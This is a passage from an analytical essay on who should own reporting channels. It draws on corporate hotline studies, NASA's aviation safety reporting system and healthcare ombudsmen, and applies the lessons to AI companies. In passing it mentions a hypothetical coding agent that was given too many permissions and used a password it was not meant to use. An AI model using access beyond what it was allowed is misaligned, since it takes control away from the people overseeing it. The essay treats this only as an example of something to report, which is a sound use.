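Hiring a contractor does not guarantee a working hotline. Fewer than 10% of the companies ran their own hotlines, so even if all of those had obstacles, at least half of the companies with obstacles must have used contractors. Some of the faults may have been the company's own, such as a wrong link on its website, but a caller who gets no answer is unlikely to care who is at fault. Soltes notes that auditors and regulators had not routinely checked hotlines, and proposes that the FBI call them, as he did. The same test would be inexpensive to run on an AI company's reporting channel, whoever owned it.

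Other weaknesses came from the companies' rules. In the 2018 version of the study, 13% of companies explicitly discouraged anonymous reports, usually by encouraging callers to identify themselves. Companies were more likely to do this if they had recent regulatory violations or if Soltes's model predicted weak internal controls. The companies that answered the bribery inquiry by saying it was acceptable to go ahead, without asking for details, also had predicted weak controls. Employees with the most to report may therefore find the least welcoming channel, and a contractor following the company's instructions can do little to change that.

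A prompt reply is also weak evidence that anyone will investigate. Soltes cites an account by a forensic audit manager at ADT, a maker of home security systems, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, nobody adequately investigated the allegations that contained enough information to act on. In one case, staff later found that the hotline had received more than seven calls over two years about the same theft. The theft cost the company over $100,000, and properly investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

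### Two million reports from one vendor

The largest body of field evidence comes from Stubben and Welch (2020), who analysed nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed US companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer and less costly material lawsuits. If a high number of reports mostly reflected bad behaviour, the opposite should have been true.

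Stubben and Welch gave figures from an earlier version of their study, covering over 900 companies, in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance of a company from the average) had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less.

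Their explanation is that reports let managers deal with problems before they reach a court. That is plausible, but well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less. The data give some support to this second explanation, since heavier users of the hotline tended to be more profitable and companies with weaker corporate governance were less likely to be active users. Hotline use was not randomly assigned, so the study cannot establish how much of the difference in lawsuits the reports caused.

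Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of whether companies fix problems. A company may avoid a lawsuit because a manager learned of a harasser and removed him, or because it paid the victim to leave quietly and kept the harasser. Court records would look much the same in both cases.

The study is weaker evidence about ownership than its size suggests. All of its data came from one hotline vendor, which Welch identifies in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* as NAVEX, the largest provider of such systems. Every company in the sample used this vendor but kept ownership of its channel. The researchers could compare companies by how much their employees used the system, but they had no in-house or independently owned hotlines for comparison. The data do show that employees will use an outside operator's system in large numbers, at an average of nearly 2,000 reports per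 company, even though their employer decides what happens next.

The vendor also has an interest in the results, because it sells the systems that the study found to be associated with fewer lawsuits. The academic summary reported no evidence that busy hotlines were associated with more reports to regulators. Welch's article on the vendor's website, which describes data from roughly 5,000 companies, makes the stronger claim that there were fewer outside reports. The difference in samples may explain this. But companies buying a hotline would like to hear that a good internal channel keeps employees from going to the authorities, so the academic summary's more cautious finding is safer to rely on.

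### What happens to an anonymous tip

Even if an outside operator brings in more reports by protecting people's names, the company may take those reports less seriously. *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (University of New Hampshire, 2010) describes an experiment in which 83 experienced audit committee members judged an allegation that executives had falsified financial reports and decided how much to spend on investigating it. Samuels and Pope recount that the members found the allegation less credible when it was anonymous and committed fewer resources to it. A study of 84 senior internal auditors had similar results.

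Anonymous channels can also draw reports away from named ones. Kaplan and Schultz (2007), in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, tested whether adding an anonymous channel could make a reporting system less effective overall. People who had an anonymous channel were less willing to use the others. If ten employees who would have given their names report anonymously instead, the company still receives ten reports but may investigate fewer of them. Anonymity is worthwhile only if it brings in enough people who would otherwise have stayed silent to make up for this.

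An operator can reduce the drawbacks of anonymity by keeping in touch with the reporter. Rahmatdi cites an experiment by Young and colleagues (2020) in which investigators found anonymous reports as credible as named ones when the investigators and reporters could exchange messages. An outside firm can relay questions and answers without telling the company who the reporter is. This may be the most useful thing a contractor does, but it works only if the company asks questions and the reporter comes back to answer them.

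Who receives the report inside the company matters too. A Canadian fraud examiner who had reviewed many companies' procedures said in response to the ACFE and IIA survey that the compliance officer who judged whether a complaint had merit often reported to the chief executive. Such an officer can dismiss a complaint about the chief executive before the board hears of it. Soltes recounts that officers at the bank Wells Fargo took no action after numerous hotline reports that employees were opening fraudulent customer accounts.

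A tip to a company-owned hotline can have consequences for the company's top executives. The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) describes a tip to the hotline of the chemical company Chemours that led to the departure of its chief executive and chief financial officer. The same events led to investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and the Department of Justice, and to a shareholder lawsuit. Chemours is only one case, and probably a well-known one because it is unusual. An AI company that wanted to allow for such consequences could have its channel send reports about senior managers straight to independent directors.

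### Employees who go to the regulator

US regulators run their own hotlines for reporting corporate misconduct, independent of the companies involved. The SEC, the IRS and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission all set them up, partly out of concern that companies' own systems would miss misconduct or ignore reports of it. Soltes cites an SEC figure that 83% of the people who reported to the agency's whistleblower hotline had already raised the concern inside their company.

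That figure is the closest this research comes to recording how people choose between channel owners, and it suggests that most of them tried their employer first. This doesn't show that they preferred their employer, because some may have felt obliged to start there or thought that skipping the step would look disloyal. The figure also leaves out employees who told nobody and those whose companies dealt with the problem, who had no reason to call the SEC. It does suggest that an outside channel will often receive a case late, after an inside one has failed. That delay could matter more for an AI incident that is still unfolding than for most accounting frauds.

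The SEC can also punish the company, which no hotline contractor can do. An employee accusing her managers may want that because she has already seen what happens when the recipient has no power over them. An employee reporting her own mistake is better off with a recipient that lacks this power.

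## Must the channel be separate from those who punish? Evidence from aviation

In May 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, invited them to report their own mistakes to it. In April 1976 it handed the job of collecting these reports to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. NASA's system, ASRS, has since taken in more than 2.3 million reports. Documents from the time support a more limited conclusion than the one its admirers often draw, that people will not report their own mistakes to an agency that can punish them.

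### A warning that one airline heard

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain.

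The United pilots reported this to their employer's new internal programme, and United warned its other pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for passing such details on to other airlines. The regulator, the FAA, had also received word of the incident before the crash, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, recalls in the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association article *Safety through confidentiality* that the FAA "said it didn't know what to do with the information".

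The pilots had filed a report, their company had acted on it, and the regulator had a copy. But TWA's pilots heard nothing about it because nobody was responsible for telling them.

### The FAA's own programme

In an earlier scheme, from 1968 to 1971, the FAA promised not to punish pilots who reported near collisions in the air. Accounts of how it ended differ. According to the agency's official chronology, reprinted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the FAA dropped the promise because later reports only confirmed what it had learned in the first year. In the law journal article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), Eisenbraun writes that reports fell dramatically once the immunity ended, until the scheme was useless. Pilots' groups also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they gave it.

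Under the new programme set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any one of them reported it in writing within five days. A co-pilot's report could therefore protect the captain and the air traffic controller. The waiver did not cover reckless operation, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crimes or accidents.

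The programme did much less to protect reporters' identities. The reporter signed the form, ticked a box to request anonymity "to the extent permitted by law", and posted it to the FAA. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, opposed the programme, as did most other aviation organisations. The union wanted a third party to process the reports and keep them confidential.

### Did nobody report?

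According to AOPA's article, the FAA's programme "had taken in no reports" after six months. If so, the enforcer's promise of immunity persuaded no one to report in that time.

The FAA signed its agreement with NASA on August 15, three and a half months after the programme began covering incidents on May 1, so the usual story that six months of silence persuaded the FAA to give up the channel cannot be right. The FAA expected to have its printed forms ready only around May 27. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976), NASA's first quarterly report on the system, mentions an original proposal for ASRS from June 1975, when the forms had been available for a few weeks at most.

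The figure of zero is doubtful too. Eisenbraun writes that the FAA ran its programme "without result", but elsewhere he calls the earlier flow of information "light" and reports that volume rose about tenfold when NASA took over. That would imply the FAA had received some reports, perhaps roughly 50 a month, since NASA received 1,464 in its first three months. However, Eisenbraun may have been comparing NASA with older schemes, and the FAA's announcement of the change states the aim of increasing "the flow of information" but gives no count.

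Most likely, the FAA received few reports and changed course because the organisations it depended on would not recommend the programme to their members. According to the chronology's entry for August 1975, reprinted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), the NASA agreement was meant to overcome fears that the FAA's programme "would not provide genuine immunity".

Immunity alone was therefore not enough. But comparing the first circular with the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) shows that the recipient of reports was not the only change in April 1976.

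| | FAA's programme, 1975 | NASA's system, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | An FAA office in Washington | A NASA research centre in California |
| Reporter's name | Protected on request, as far as the law allowed | On a tear-off strip that NASA returned, keeping no copy |
| Reports of reckless or wilful conduct | Outside the waiver | Outside the waiver, but the FAA could not use the report itself for discipline |
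| Outside oversight | Periodic meetings with aviation groups | A committee of industry, consumers, the military, NASA and the FAA |
| Aviation organisations | Mostly opposed | Agreed to recommend it |

The waiver itself hardly changed. The organisations also won a promise that the database would not name airlines or give the make and model of aircraft.

Nobody tried an FAA-run channel with a tear-off strip and an oversight committee, so we can't separate the effect of NASA's independence from the effects of the other changes. The pilots' union had asked for a third party, so my best guess is that independence won the unions' support, which then led people to report. An AI channel that was just as separate from the enforcer but lacked engineers' support might do much worse.

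### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot descends below her assigned altitude and reports it to ASRS, putting her name and telephone number on the form's identification strip. A NASA reviewer with legal training reads the report first. If it describes a crime, it goes to the Justice Department, and if it describes an accident, to the National Transportation Safety Board, both with her name attached. William Reynard, a former ASRS director, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that staff tell the reporter when this happens. The protection therefore roughly excludes reports of serious harm.

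Otherwise the report goes to an analyst with experience in that branch of aviation, who may telephone her. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. NASA asks for names so that analysts can make these calls. The analyst then removes the strip, stamps it and posts it back to her as proof that she reported. The analyst also deletes anything else in the text that could identify her. NASA's goal in the early years was to finish this within 72 hours. The confidential report therefore becomes anonymous within days, and NASA then has no name to give to the FAA, an airline or a court.

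Reporters seem to have trusted this arrangement from the beginning, since more than 99% of the first 1,464 reports carried a name. Employees asked about corporate hotlines tend to prefer anonymity, but pilots who had a confidential alternative rarely reported anonymously. They also had a selfish reason to sign, because NASA needed an address to return the strip they used as proof for the waiver.

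The reporter gets the strip along with two blank forms, a thank-you letter and the latest issue of Callback, a monthly newsletter of lessons from other people's reports. Reynard thinks few things are as frustrating as volunteering information to a government body that asked for it and hearing nothing back.

An analyst codes each report for a database, and a second analyst checks the work. When a report describes a hazard that someone could remove, ASRS alerts whoever has the authority to act, using an Alert Bulletin for more serious hazards and a For Your Information notice for lesser ones. ASRS does not recommend a remedy, and under its mandate, analysts may not contact anyone else to verify or refute a report. A body with these rules could pass on the engineer's account of her coding agent but could not find out why the agent used the password.

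NASA owns the system and pays for its director, while a contractor's staff run it. As the funder, the FAA kept control of the budget and the waiver, and within three years it tried to withdraw the waiver.

### Cutting the immunity

In March 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed to end the waiver but keep NASA's confidentiality. The FAA still would not see the reports, but a pilot it caught by other means could no longer escape punishment by having filed one.

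Bond had a serious argument. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and the waiver prevented another 116. At least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also doubted that the FAA was learning much in return, since it already knew about most of the problems that ASRS identified.

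The FAA caused some of this damage itself. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the agency, found that about 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. The waiver was also seldom relevant across all kinds of flying: in a sample of about 3,300 FAA queries from 1978, NASA had a matching report for only 175. Airline pilots probably knew the scheme better than most pilots and used it more.

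Aviation groups reacted fiercely, and were partly mistaken. The president of the pilots' union said that nobody would supply detailed information and then let the FAA "build a case against him", although Bond's plan would not have let the FAA use the reports. Eisenbraun attributes the confusion to the FAA's poor credibility. A distrusted funder can therefore damage a channel just by proposing to change the part it controls, even when the owner's promises stay the same.

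Bond settled for a compromise, which took effect in July 1979. The waiver now protects only the person who files. The FAA can still find that she committed a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the past five years
- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have

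Later versions added the five-year limit and the allowance for late discovery. In exchange, the FAA turned its promise not to use the reports into a binding regulation.

This is a better test of immunity than the events of 1975, because NASA owned the channel before and after. Reports rose from more than 5,000 a year to 32,000 a year by 1997, when they should have fallen if the broad waiver had been what kept people reporting. Reynard concluded that a system could conceivably work without a waiver of punishment, but that a ban on using the report against its author "is essential". That supports the narrower kind of safe harbour for AI companies, which protects the report but not the conduct it describes.

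Under the old rule, one report covered everyone, but under the new one each crew member needs their own, so the number of reports could rise without crews disclosing any more events. Eisenbraun predicted this.

Air traffic controllers also began filing far fewer reports. John Leyden, the president of their union, warned in 1979 that controllers would hesitate to report fully if it could implicate colleagues. At the time they supplied 44.5% of about 14,000 reports, or more than 170 a month. They filed 83 in March 1996 and only 52 in February 2001, the latter according to NASA's *The ASRS Celebrates Its 25th Anniversary* (2001). The government had dismissed most of the country's controllers after a strike in 1981, which may well explain more of this decline than the waiver does. Still, total reports grew several times over while the controllers' share nearly disappeared. Bond had estimated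 that six in ten reports of human error came from someone other than the person who erred, and a waiver that covers only the person reporting does least to encourage those reports.

### Fifty years of reports

| Period | Reports received |
|---|---|
| April to July 1976 | 1,464 in three months |
| Late 1970s | More than 5,000 a year |
| 1997 | About 32,000 a year |
| 2007 | 45,603 |
| 2016 | 91,970 |
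| February 2026 | 8,846 in one month |

The 1997 figure comes from *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), which puts the early rate at about 3,000 reports a year. That is too low, since NASA received nearly half that number in the system's first three months. The 2007 and 2016 figures come from Connell's (2017) slides, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month.

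In 2012 the system received 71,540 reports. Connell estimates that about 1.14 million people in US aviation could have filed one, which gives 63 reports per 1,000 people. Even the corporate lines with friendly names received only about 23 calls per 1,000 employees. The comparison is rough, because reporting a missed altitude is much easier than reporting a fraud, and many licensed pilots seldom fly.

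The growth in reports also overstates people's trust in NASA, because many reports now come from airlines, which collect them in their own programmes and forward them to ASRS. A pilot who fills in her employer's form may be thinking of her employer rather than NASA.

Connell told AOPA that the reporting program's budget had been flat since 1997, while the number of reports had roughly tripled by 2017. Staff still screen every report, but only about 7% appear in the public database. The FAA has limited what NASA can do with the reports through funding, without needing to interfere in NASA's work.

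NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. Most of the early reports from pilots came from professional crews. Private pilots flying by sight rather than by instruments filed too few, though they could have told NASA more about weather. Near misses can also be reported in different places from the accidents that people most want to prevent. The FAA found that most of the hazardous near collisions reported for 1968 had happened in crowded airspace near large airports with air traffic control, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that most of that year's 38 collisions had happened at or near airports without air traffic control. More people notice a close call where there is a controller. An AI channel would have a similar bias towards failures in closely watched systems, so a lab with good monitoring could easily look more dangerous than a careless one.

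### From alert to repair

ASRS has a long record of getting specific hazards removed. In one case, a Las Vegas controller directed a pilot at night to fly at 3,500 feet over terrain where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second of its kind. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. In a later case, pilots complained of blinding glare from an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert. ASRS issued an alert, the complaints reached the state's energy commission, and the operator eventually repositioned the mirrors.

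The overall figures are less impressive. NASA's first quarterly report and Connell's slides both count what recipients did with the alerts:

| | April to July 1976 | 2007 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,464 | 691,373 |
| Alerts issued | 130 | 2,100 |
| Replies | 108 | 887 |
| Action completed, begun or planned after the alert | 51 | About 290 |
| Such action as a share of alerts | 39% | 14% |

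Connell's slides describe 62% of the replies from 2007 to 2016 as positive, but that includes replies from recipients who had already started on the problem, who agreed with the facts but saw nothing wrong, or who could not resolve it. The alert itself had led to action in only 33% of replies. In another 21%, recipients disputed the alert's accuracy, and in 13% they found too little information to act on. Both problems are a foreseeable result of forbidding analysts to check what they are told.

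In that decade, one alert went out for every 329 reports, and one known repair followed for roughly every 2,400. Many of the other reports described a slip that no engineer could fix, or repeated a known hazard. Some recipients may have acted without replying, and the figures leave out changes to training and national rules. For example, NASA says the reports contributed to the rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical phases of flight. The easiest hazards may also have been fixed first, which would explain part of the fall from 39% to 14%. But recipients did not have to answer alerts, and more than half apparently didn't.

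In the early years, the FAA did not reliably fix even the hazards it knew about. GAO's *How To Improve The Federal Aviation Administration's Ability To Deal With Safety* (1980), a review by Congress's auditors, found that known problems had persisted for years. In 1973, for example, the FAA made setting criteria for child restraints on aircraft a high priority, but it later downgraded the project and cancelled it in May 1978. That December, two infants died in a crash in Oregon, and the FAA restarted the work. ASRS, as an independent channel, can warn the FAA about a hazard but has no power to make it act.

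Independence did make it harder for the FAA to ignore the overall findings from the reports. Shortly before the dispute over the waiver, NASA had published an analysis that contradicted the FAA's projections of near collisions in controlled airspace. Some critics suspected that this was why Bond wanted to weaken the system. Whatever his motives, the FAA could not have suppressed NASA's analysis the way pilots thought it had suppressed their data in the 1960s.

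### Airlines and regulators as owners

Airline-run reporting suggests that a channel can work without being separate from the enforcer. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots report to their own company under an agreement between the airline, the union and the FAA. The FAA, which enforces aviation rules, offers limited immunity and sits with the company and the union on the committee that reviews reports. Pilots still use these programmes heavily.

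They do so because the agreement limits in advance what the enforcer can do and gives the union a say in each case, so the separation is contractual. One advantage over ASRS is that the committee includes people who can change the airline's procedures. NASA's *ASRS* grants that such "closed" systems can gather details a national one might miss and produce solutions that suit the company. But it also warns that fear of liability can distort an airline's investigation, that a company may suppress embarrassing findings, and that other airlines learn nothing unless the company shares its data. NASA has an interest in making this case, but United's warning of 1974 illustrates the last problem well. Sharing data with ASRS removes much of that problem, and most of the airlines with such programmes supported doing so.

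However, airlines choose whether to join the FAA's voluntary programmes. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes a GAO finding that not all carriers participate and that the FAA lacks carrier-specific information on why. A pilot whose airline has no programme can still report to NASA, which is a strong reason to have an outside channel even where company channels work well.

Britain's Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) dates from 1982 and is now run as a charity outside government. As with ASRS, the aviation regulator provides funding but does not handle reporters' names.

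The European Union instead made companies legally responsible for most of the work. Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation staff to report listed kinds of occurrence within 72 hours, usually to their employer, which has another 72 hours to inform the authority. If the company identifies a safety risk, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. Employers may not penalise staff over what they report, and states may not prosecute inadvertent breaches that they know about only from a report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

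Europe's deadlines address ASRS's greatest weakness, because a company that must send in results cannot leave an alert unanswered. But under this system, a worried employee has to trust the law to restrain both her employer and the authority. The regulation also lets staff report voluntarily, and it requires each country to name a body that hears complaints from employees who were punished anyway.

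### Copies in hospitals and on the railways

NASA later ran a Patient Safety Reporting System for US veterans' hospitals alongside the hospitals' internal one, but unlike ASRS, it did not last. The conditions that had helped NASA with pilots were mostly missing. Pilots mainly feared the FAA, which could agree to waive its penalties. A nurse may fear her supervisor, a lawsuit and a licensing board all at once, and no single partner could protect her from all three. The hospitals' own staff could also examine a patient's records and change a procedure, and NASA could do neither. An engineer at an AI company is closer to the nurse than to the pilot, both in having several parties to fear and in having colleagues who can investigate and fix problems in ways an outside body can't.

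The engineer may also want to blow the whistle or hold someone to account, but according to Connell's slides, ASRS is not meant for either. A channel like NASA's would suit her if she gave an agent too many permissions by mistake, but if her managers skipped a safety test, it would delete their company's name from her report.

The railway version is better at getting problems fixed, because people who know the railway decide what to fix while an outside agency holds the reporters' names. NASA and the Federal Railroad Administration signed an agreement in 2010 for the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, in which NASA receives reports from railway workers and removes identifying details. NASA then passes each report to a team of union members, managers and the regulator at the railway concerned, which looks for causes and proposes corrections.

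But workers get the protection only if their railway agrees to take part. Most of the largest freight railways stayed out for years and promised to join only after a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023.

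## Do independent channels get problems fixed? Evidence from healthcare ombudsmen

NASA's analysts are not allowed to check what pilots tell them, and no one has to respond to their alerts. Healthcare ombudsmen, officials who receive complaints about an institution and seek a remedy, have more power. They can usually examine the evidence and later ask how the institution responded, but they can rarely order it to act.

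Three channels in health care have very different owners. Every US state has an ombudsman for people who live in nursing homes and similar facilities. Hospital staff in England can take a concern to a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, who works for the hospital. Patients in England who are unhappy with how the National Health Service (NHS) answered their complaint can go to a national ombudsman who reports to Parliament.

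| | US nursing home ombudsmen | England's guardians | UK national ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The state's agency on ageing, or an organisation it hires | The hospital or other employer | The Crown |
| Who pays | Federal and state governments, with much unpaid help from volunteers | The employer | Parliament, through the Treasury |
| Who complains | Mostly residents and their families | Staff | The public, usually after complaining locally |
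| Main powers | Entering homes, seeing residents, reading records with permission | Taking concerns to managers and the board | Compelling evidence, reporting to Parliament |
| Complaints in a year | 205,322 | 37,770 | More than 38,000 |
| Best available sign of results | 72% resolved or partly resolved to the complainant's satisfaction | 75.9% of those who gave feedback would speak up again | About 99% compliance with recommendations |

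The figures in the last row measure different things, so they cannot show which arrangement works best.

### Where states put the nursing home ombudsman

The Older Americans Act, a US federal law, requires each state to have an ombudsman's office. Ombudsmen and their volunteers visit care homes and talk to residents in private. If staff leave a resident's call bell unanswered at night, the ombudsman can raise it with the manager the next morning. If the manager does nothing, the ombudsman can refer the home to the state's licensing agency, which can penalise it.

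Some states keep the ombudsman's office in a department that also licenses nursing homes or pays for residents' care. Others make it a separate agency or hire a non-profit to run it. An ombudsman in the licensing department may have to complain that her own colleagues inspected a home badly. If her department pays for care, hiring the extra night staff she asks for would raise its costs. A non-profit avoids both problems but depends on the state to renew its contract.

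*Real People Real Problems* (1995), the Institute of Medicine's evaluation of the programme, explains that Congress has always prohibited conflicts of interest in it and placed more emphasis on them in 1992. The law bars states from contracting the office out to a body that licenses nursing homes or to a trade association of homes. A state may still run the office itself inside a department that licenses homes, but it must then identify the conflict, remove or remedy it, and report what it did. The Massachusetts Office of the State Long-Term Care Ombudsman's *Annual Report Summary*, for example, has a section on organisational conflicts of interest.

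### Does placement predict results?

We cannot tell from the main studies whether a more independent office gets more problems fixed. An Institute of Medicine committee examined conflicts of interest and effectiveness in state long-term care ombudsman programmes. Its chapter *Effectiveness of the State Long-Term Care Ombudsman Programs* describes how the committee struggled to judge effectiveness because states did not collect uniform data on what their programmes did or achieved, and researchers did not agree on what to measure. The committee did conclude that the ombudsman programme had too few staff and too little money for its responsibilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Older Americans Act* (2009).

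In *State Long Term Care Ombudsman Programs* (2004), Estes, Zulman and colleagues tested whether a programme's effectiveness was associated with the office's placement and autonomy, its resources, and its relations with other organisations. They telephoned ombudsmen from all 50 states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico. But they measured effectiveness by the ombudsmen's own ratings of their programmes.

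Relying on self-rated success is a serious weakness for the question of placement. An ombudsman whose department head interferes may blame the interference for poor results that have another cause, while one who has never challenged her department may feel both free and effective. A link between autonomy and self-rated success would therefore be good evidence of how ombudsmen see their jobs but weak evidence of whether problems such as unanswered call bells get fixed.

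A later study by Estes, Lohrer and Goldberg, *Factors Associated with Perceived Effectiveness of Local Long-Term Care Ombudsman Programs*, covered 73 local programmes in New York and California. In California, the quality of training had the strongest association with effectiveness, which was again measured by perceptions. Still, training is much easier to change than the structure of a state government, so it would be a pity to neglect it while arguing about placement.

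Measuring the care itself would be better. Schede (2005) describes a 1993 study that used a random sample of 210 nursing homes in Missouri to test whether ombudsman programmes were associated with better care. A study like this could help a legislature decide whether to have an ombudsman. Deciding where to put the office would require comparing homes across states with different arrangements, and those states differ in many other ways.

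The best national figures come from the programme's own reporting system. In the year to September 2024, ombudsmen handled 205,322 complaints and resolved or partly resolved 72% of them (about 148,000) to the satisfaction of the resident or complainant, even though they cannot order anyone to fix a problem, according to Consumer Voice's *The Long-Term Care Ombudsman Program* (2025). The 72% combines full and partial success, and the ombudsmen's own offices supply the data.

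Comparing this rate between states would not settle where the office should sit either. An office that feels free to criticise the state will probably take on complaints about state policy, which are harder to resolve than complaints about cold dinners, so doing its job could lower its success rate.

### Outsiders who visit

In the same year, the Massachusetts office closed 2,215 cases. Residents brought 1,571 of them, and relatives, friends and other representatives brought 505. The ombudsman's own programme opened 81. The homes' staff brought 15, less than 1% of the total.

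The programme exists for residents, so many care assistants may not think of taking their own concerns to it. But they see more of what happens in a home than anyone else, and an outside office with a good legal position received almost no cases from them. Ombudsmen opened more than five times as many cases themselves as staff brought to them. An outside channel that relied only on reports would have missed those 81 cases.

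Visits take many hours, and most of the people who make them are unpaid. AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, found that volunteers gave more than 600,000 hours in 2016 and fewer than 300,000 in 2024. If a full-time worker does 2,000 hours a year, the programme has lost the equivalent of at least 150 of them. Ombudsmen investigated more than 282,000 complaints in 2007, so the 2024 total, which AARP calls a record, can only be a record for recent years. The programme had over 12,600 volunteers in 2007, and complaints may have fallen afterwards partly because fewer people were visiting to hear them.

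A state could meet every rule on conflicts of interest even if most residents never saw an ombudsman. In 1999 the federal health department's inspector general recommended guidelines on how often ombudsmen should visit, how long they should stay and how many beds each should cover, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### A guardian on the hospital's payroll

England tried to solve the problem of access by giving each hospital a guardian, an employee to whom other staff can take concerns. The role followed a 2015 review by the barrister Robert Francis of how the NHS treated staff who spoke up. For example, a nurse who has twice told her manager, without result, that the ward is dangerously short of staff can tell the guardian in confidence. The guardian takes the concern to someone who can act and makes sure the nurse gets an answer.

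The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) covers nine years, in which guardians handled about 210,000 cases:

| | 2017/18 | 2019/20 | 2022/23 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 7,087 | 16,199 | 25,209 | 37,770 |
| Anonymous | 17.7% | 12.6% | 9.4% | 12.4% |
| About patient safety or quality | 32.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Involving perceived detriment | 5.1% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
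| Would speak up again, of those giving feedback | No figure | 85.3% | 83.2% | 75.9% |

The increase in guardians explains only part of the growth in cases. According to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026), NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, had about 200 guardians in 2017 and 417 in March 2026. Cases per guardian in trusts therefore rose from about 35 a year to about 81. Trusts employ roughly 1.5 million people, so their guardians now hear about 22 cases a year per 1,000 employees. That is close to the rate for US corporate lines with friendly names such as "Help Line".

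Seven out of eight people who use a guardian give their name. That is lower than the share of pilots who signed their early reports to NASA, but high for a channel the employer owns. Staff who completely distrust the hospital probably never contact a guardian, so the figure covers only those who trusted one enough to try.

One case in the annual report shows how a guardian can earn that trust. Simon Holbrook, the guardian at an ambulance service, supported a colleague who disclosed a sexual assault. The colleague had told others only parts of the story before, but told Holbrook all of it because he seemed independent, even though the same employer paid him, and because he promised confidentiality. The case also exposed gaps in how the organisation handled such reports, and the colleague later chose to leave.

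Guardians can also find people who would never look for them, an advantage no national office could match. The Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust gave its guardians a network of 16 volunteers from different jobs. The volunteer for buildings and facilities brought in hospital porters, whose concerns no one had heard before.

### What the guardians' figures leave out

The number of cases about patient safety has nearly tripled since 2017/18, from 2,266 to 6,618, but their share of all cases has fallen by almost half. Complaints about colleagues' attitudes and behaviour are now far more common. These can affect safety too, since a nurse who is afraid of a surgeon may not point out a surgical error. But a channel that anyone can use for anything will fill up with workplace disputes, and somebody has to find the urgent dangers among them. An AI company's internal channel would have the same problem.

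In 1,104 cases in 2025/26, someone felt they had suffered detriment for speaking up. This is probably an undercount, because a nurse who loses shifts six months later may not go back to the guardian to report it. Local accounts can also be much worse than the national average. *Staff tell Putney hospital bosses that speaking up brings repercussions* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that in October 2026, staff of the group that runs two hospitals in south-west London told its board in public that colleagues who raised concerns faced repercussions.

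Feedback covers only about 28% of the latest year's cases. Among people who gave it, the share who would speak up again has fallen by nine percentage points since 2019/20. Most of that drop came from a rise in the share who did not know, from 6.5% to 14.3%. The share answering "no" barely changed, from 2.6% in 2019/20 to 2.8% in 2025/26.

The NHS's annual staff survey suggests why people might be unsure. In 2025, 71.1% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% trusted their organisation to address them. For concerns in general, the figures were 61.5% and 47.6%. The National Guardian's Office called this a widening "action gap". A guardian can do a lot to make staff feel safe, by being approachable and keeping names secret, but whether staff trust the organisation to act depends on managers.

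It is also impossible to calculate what share of concerns led to a fix. According to *Turning data into intelligence*, a commentary on guardians' data, nobody collects national figures on the outcomes of cases that a guardian does not escalate, such as those that end with a conversation with a line manager. These cases make up a large part of guardians' work. After nine years and about 210,000 cases, the NHS therefore has data on how many people spoke up and whether they would do so again, but no national count of what changed as a result.

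### Working for the people you challenge

A hospital can weaken its guardian without interfering in a case, by giving her too few hours or making sure that the chief executive is always too busy to see her. The same commentary quotes the only systematic study of the role so far, which found "wide variability" in how trusts had implemented and resourced it.

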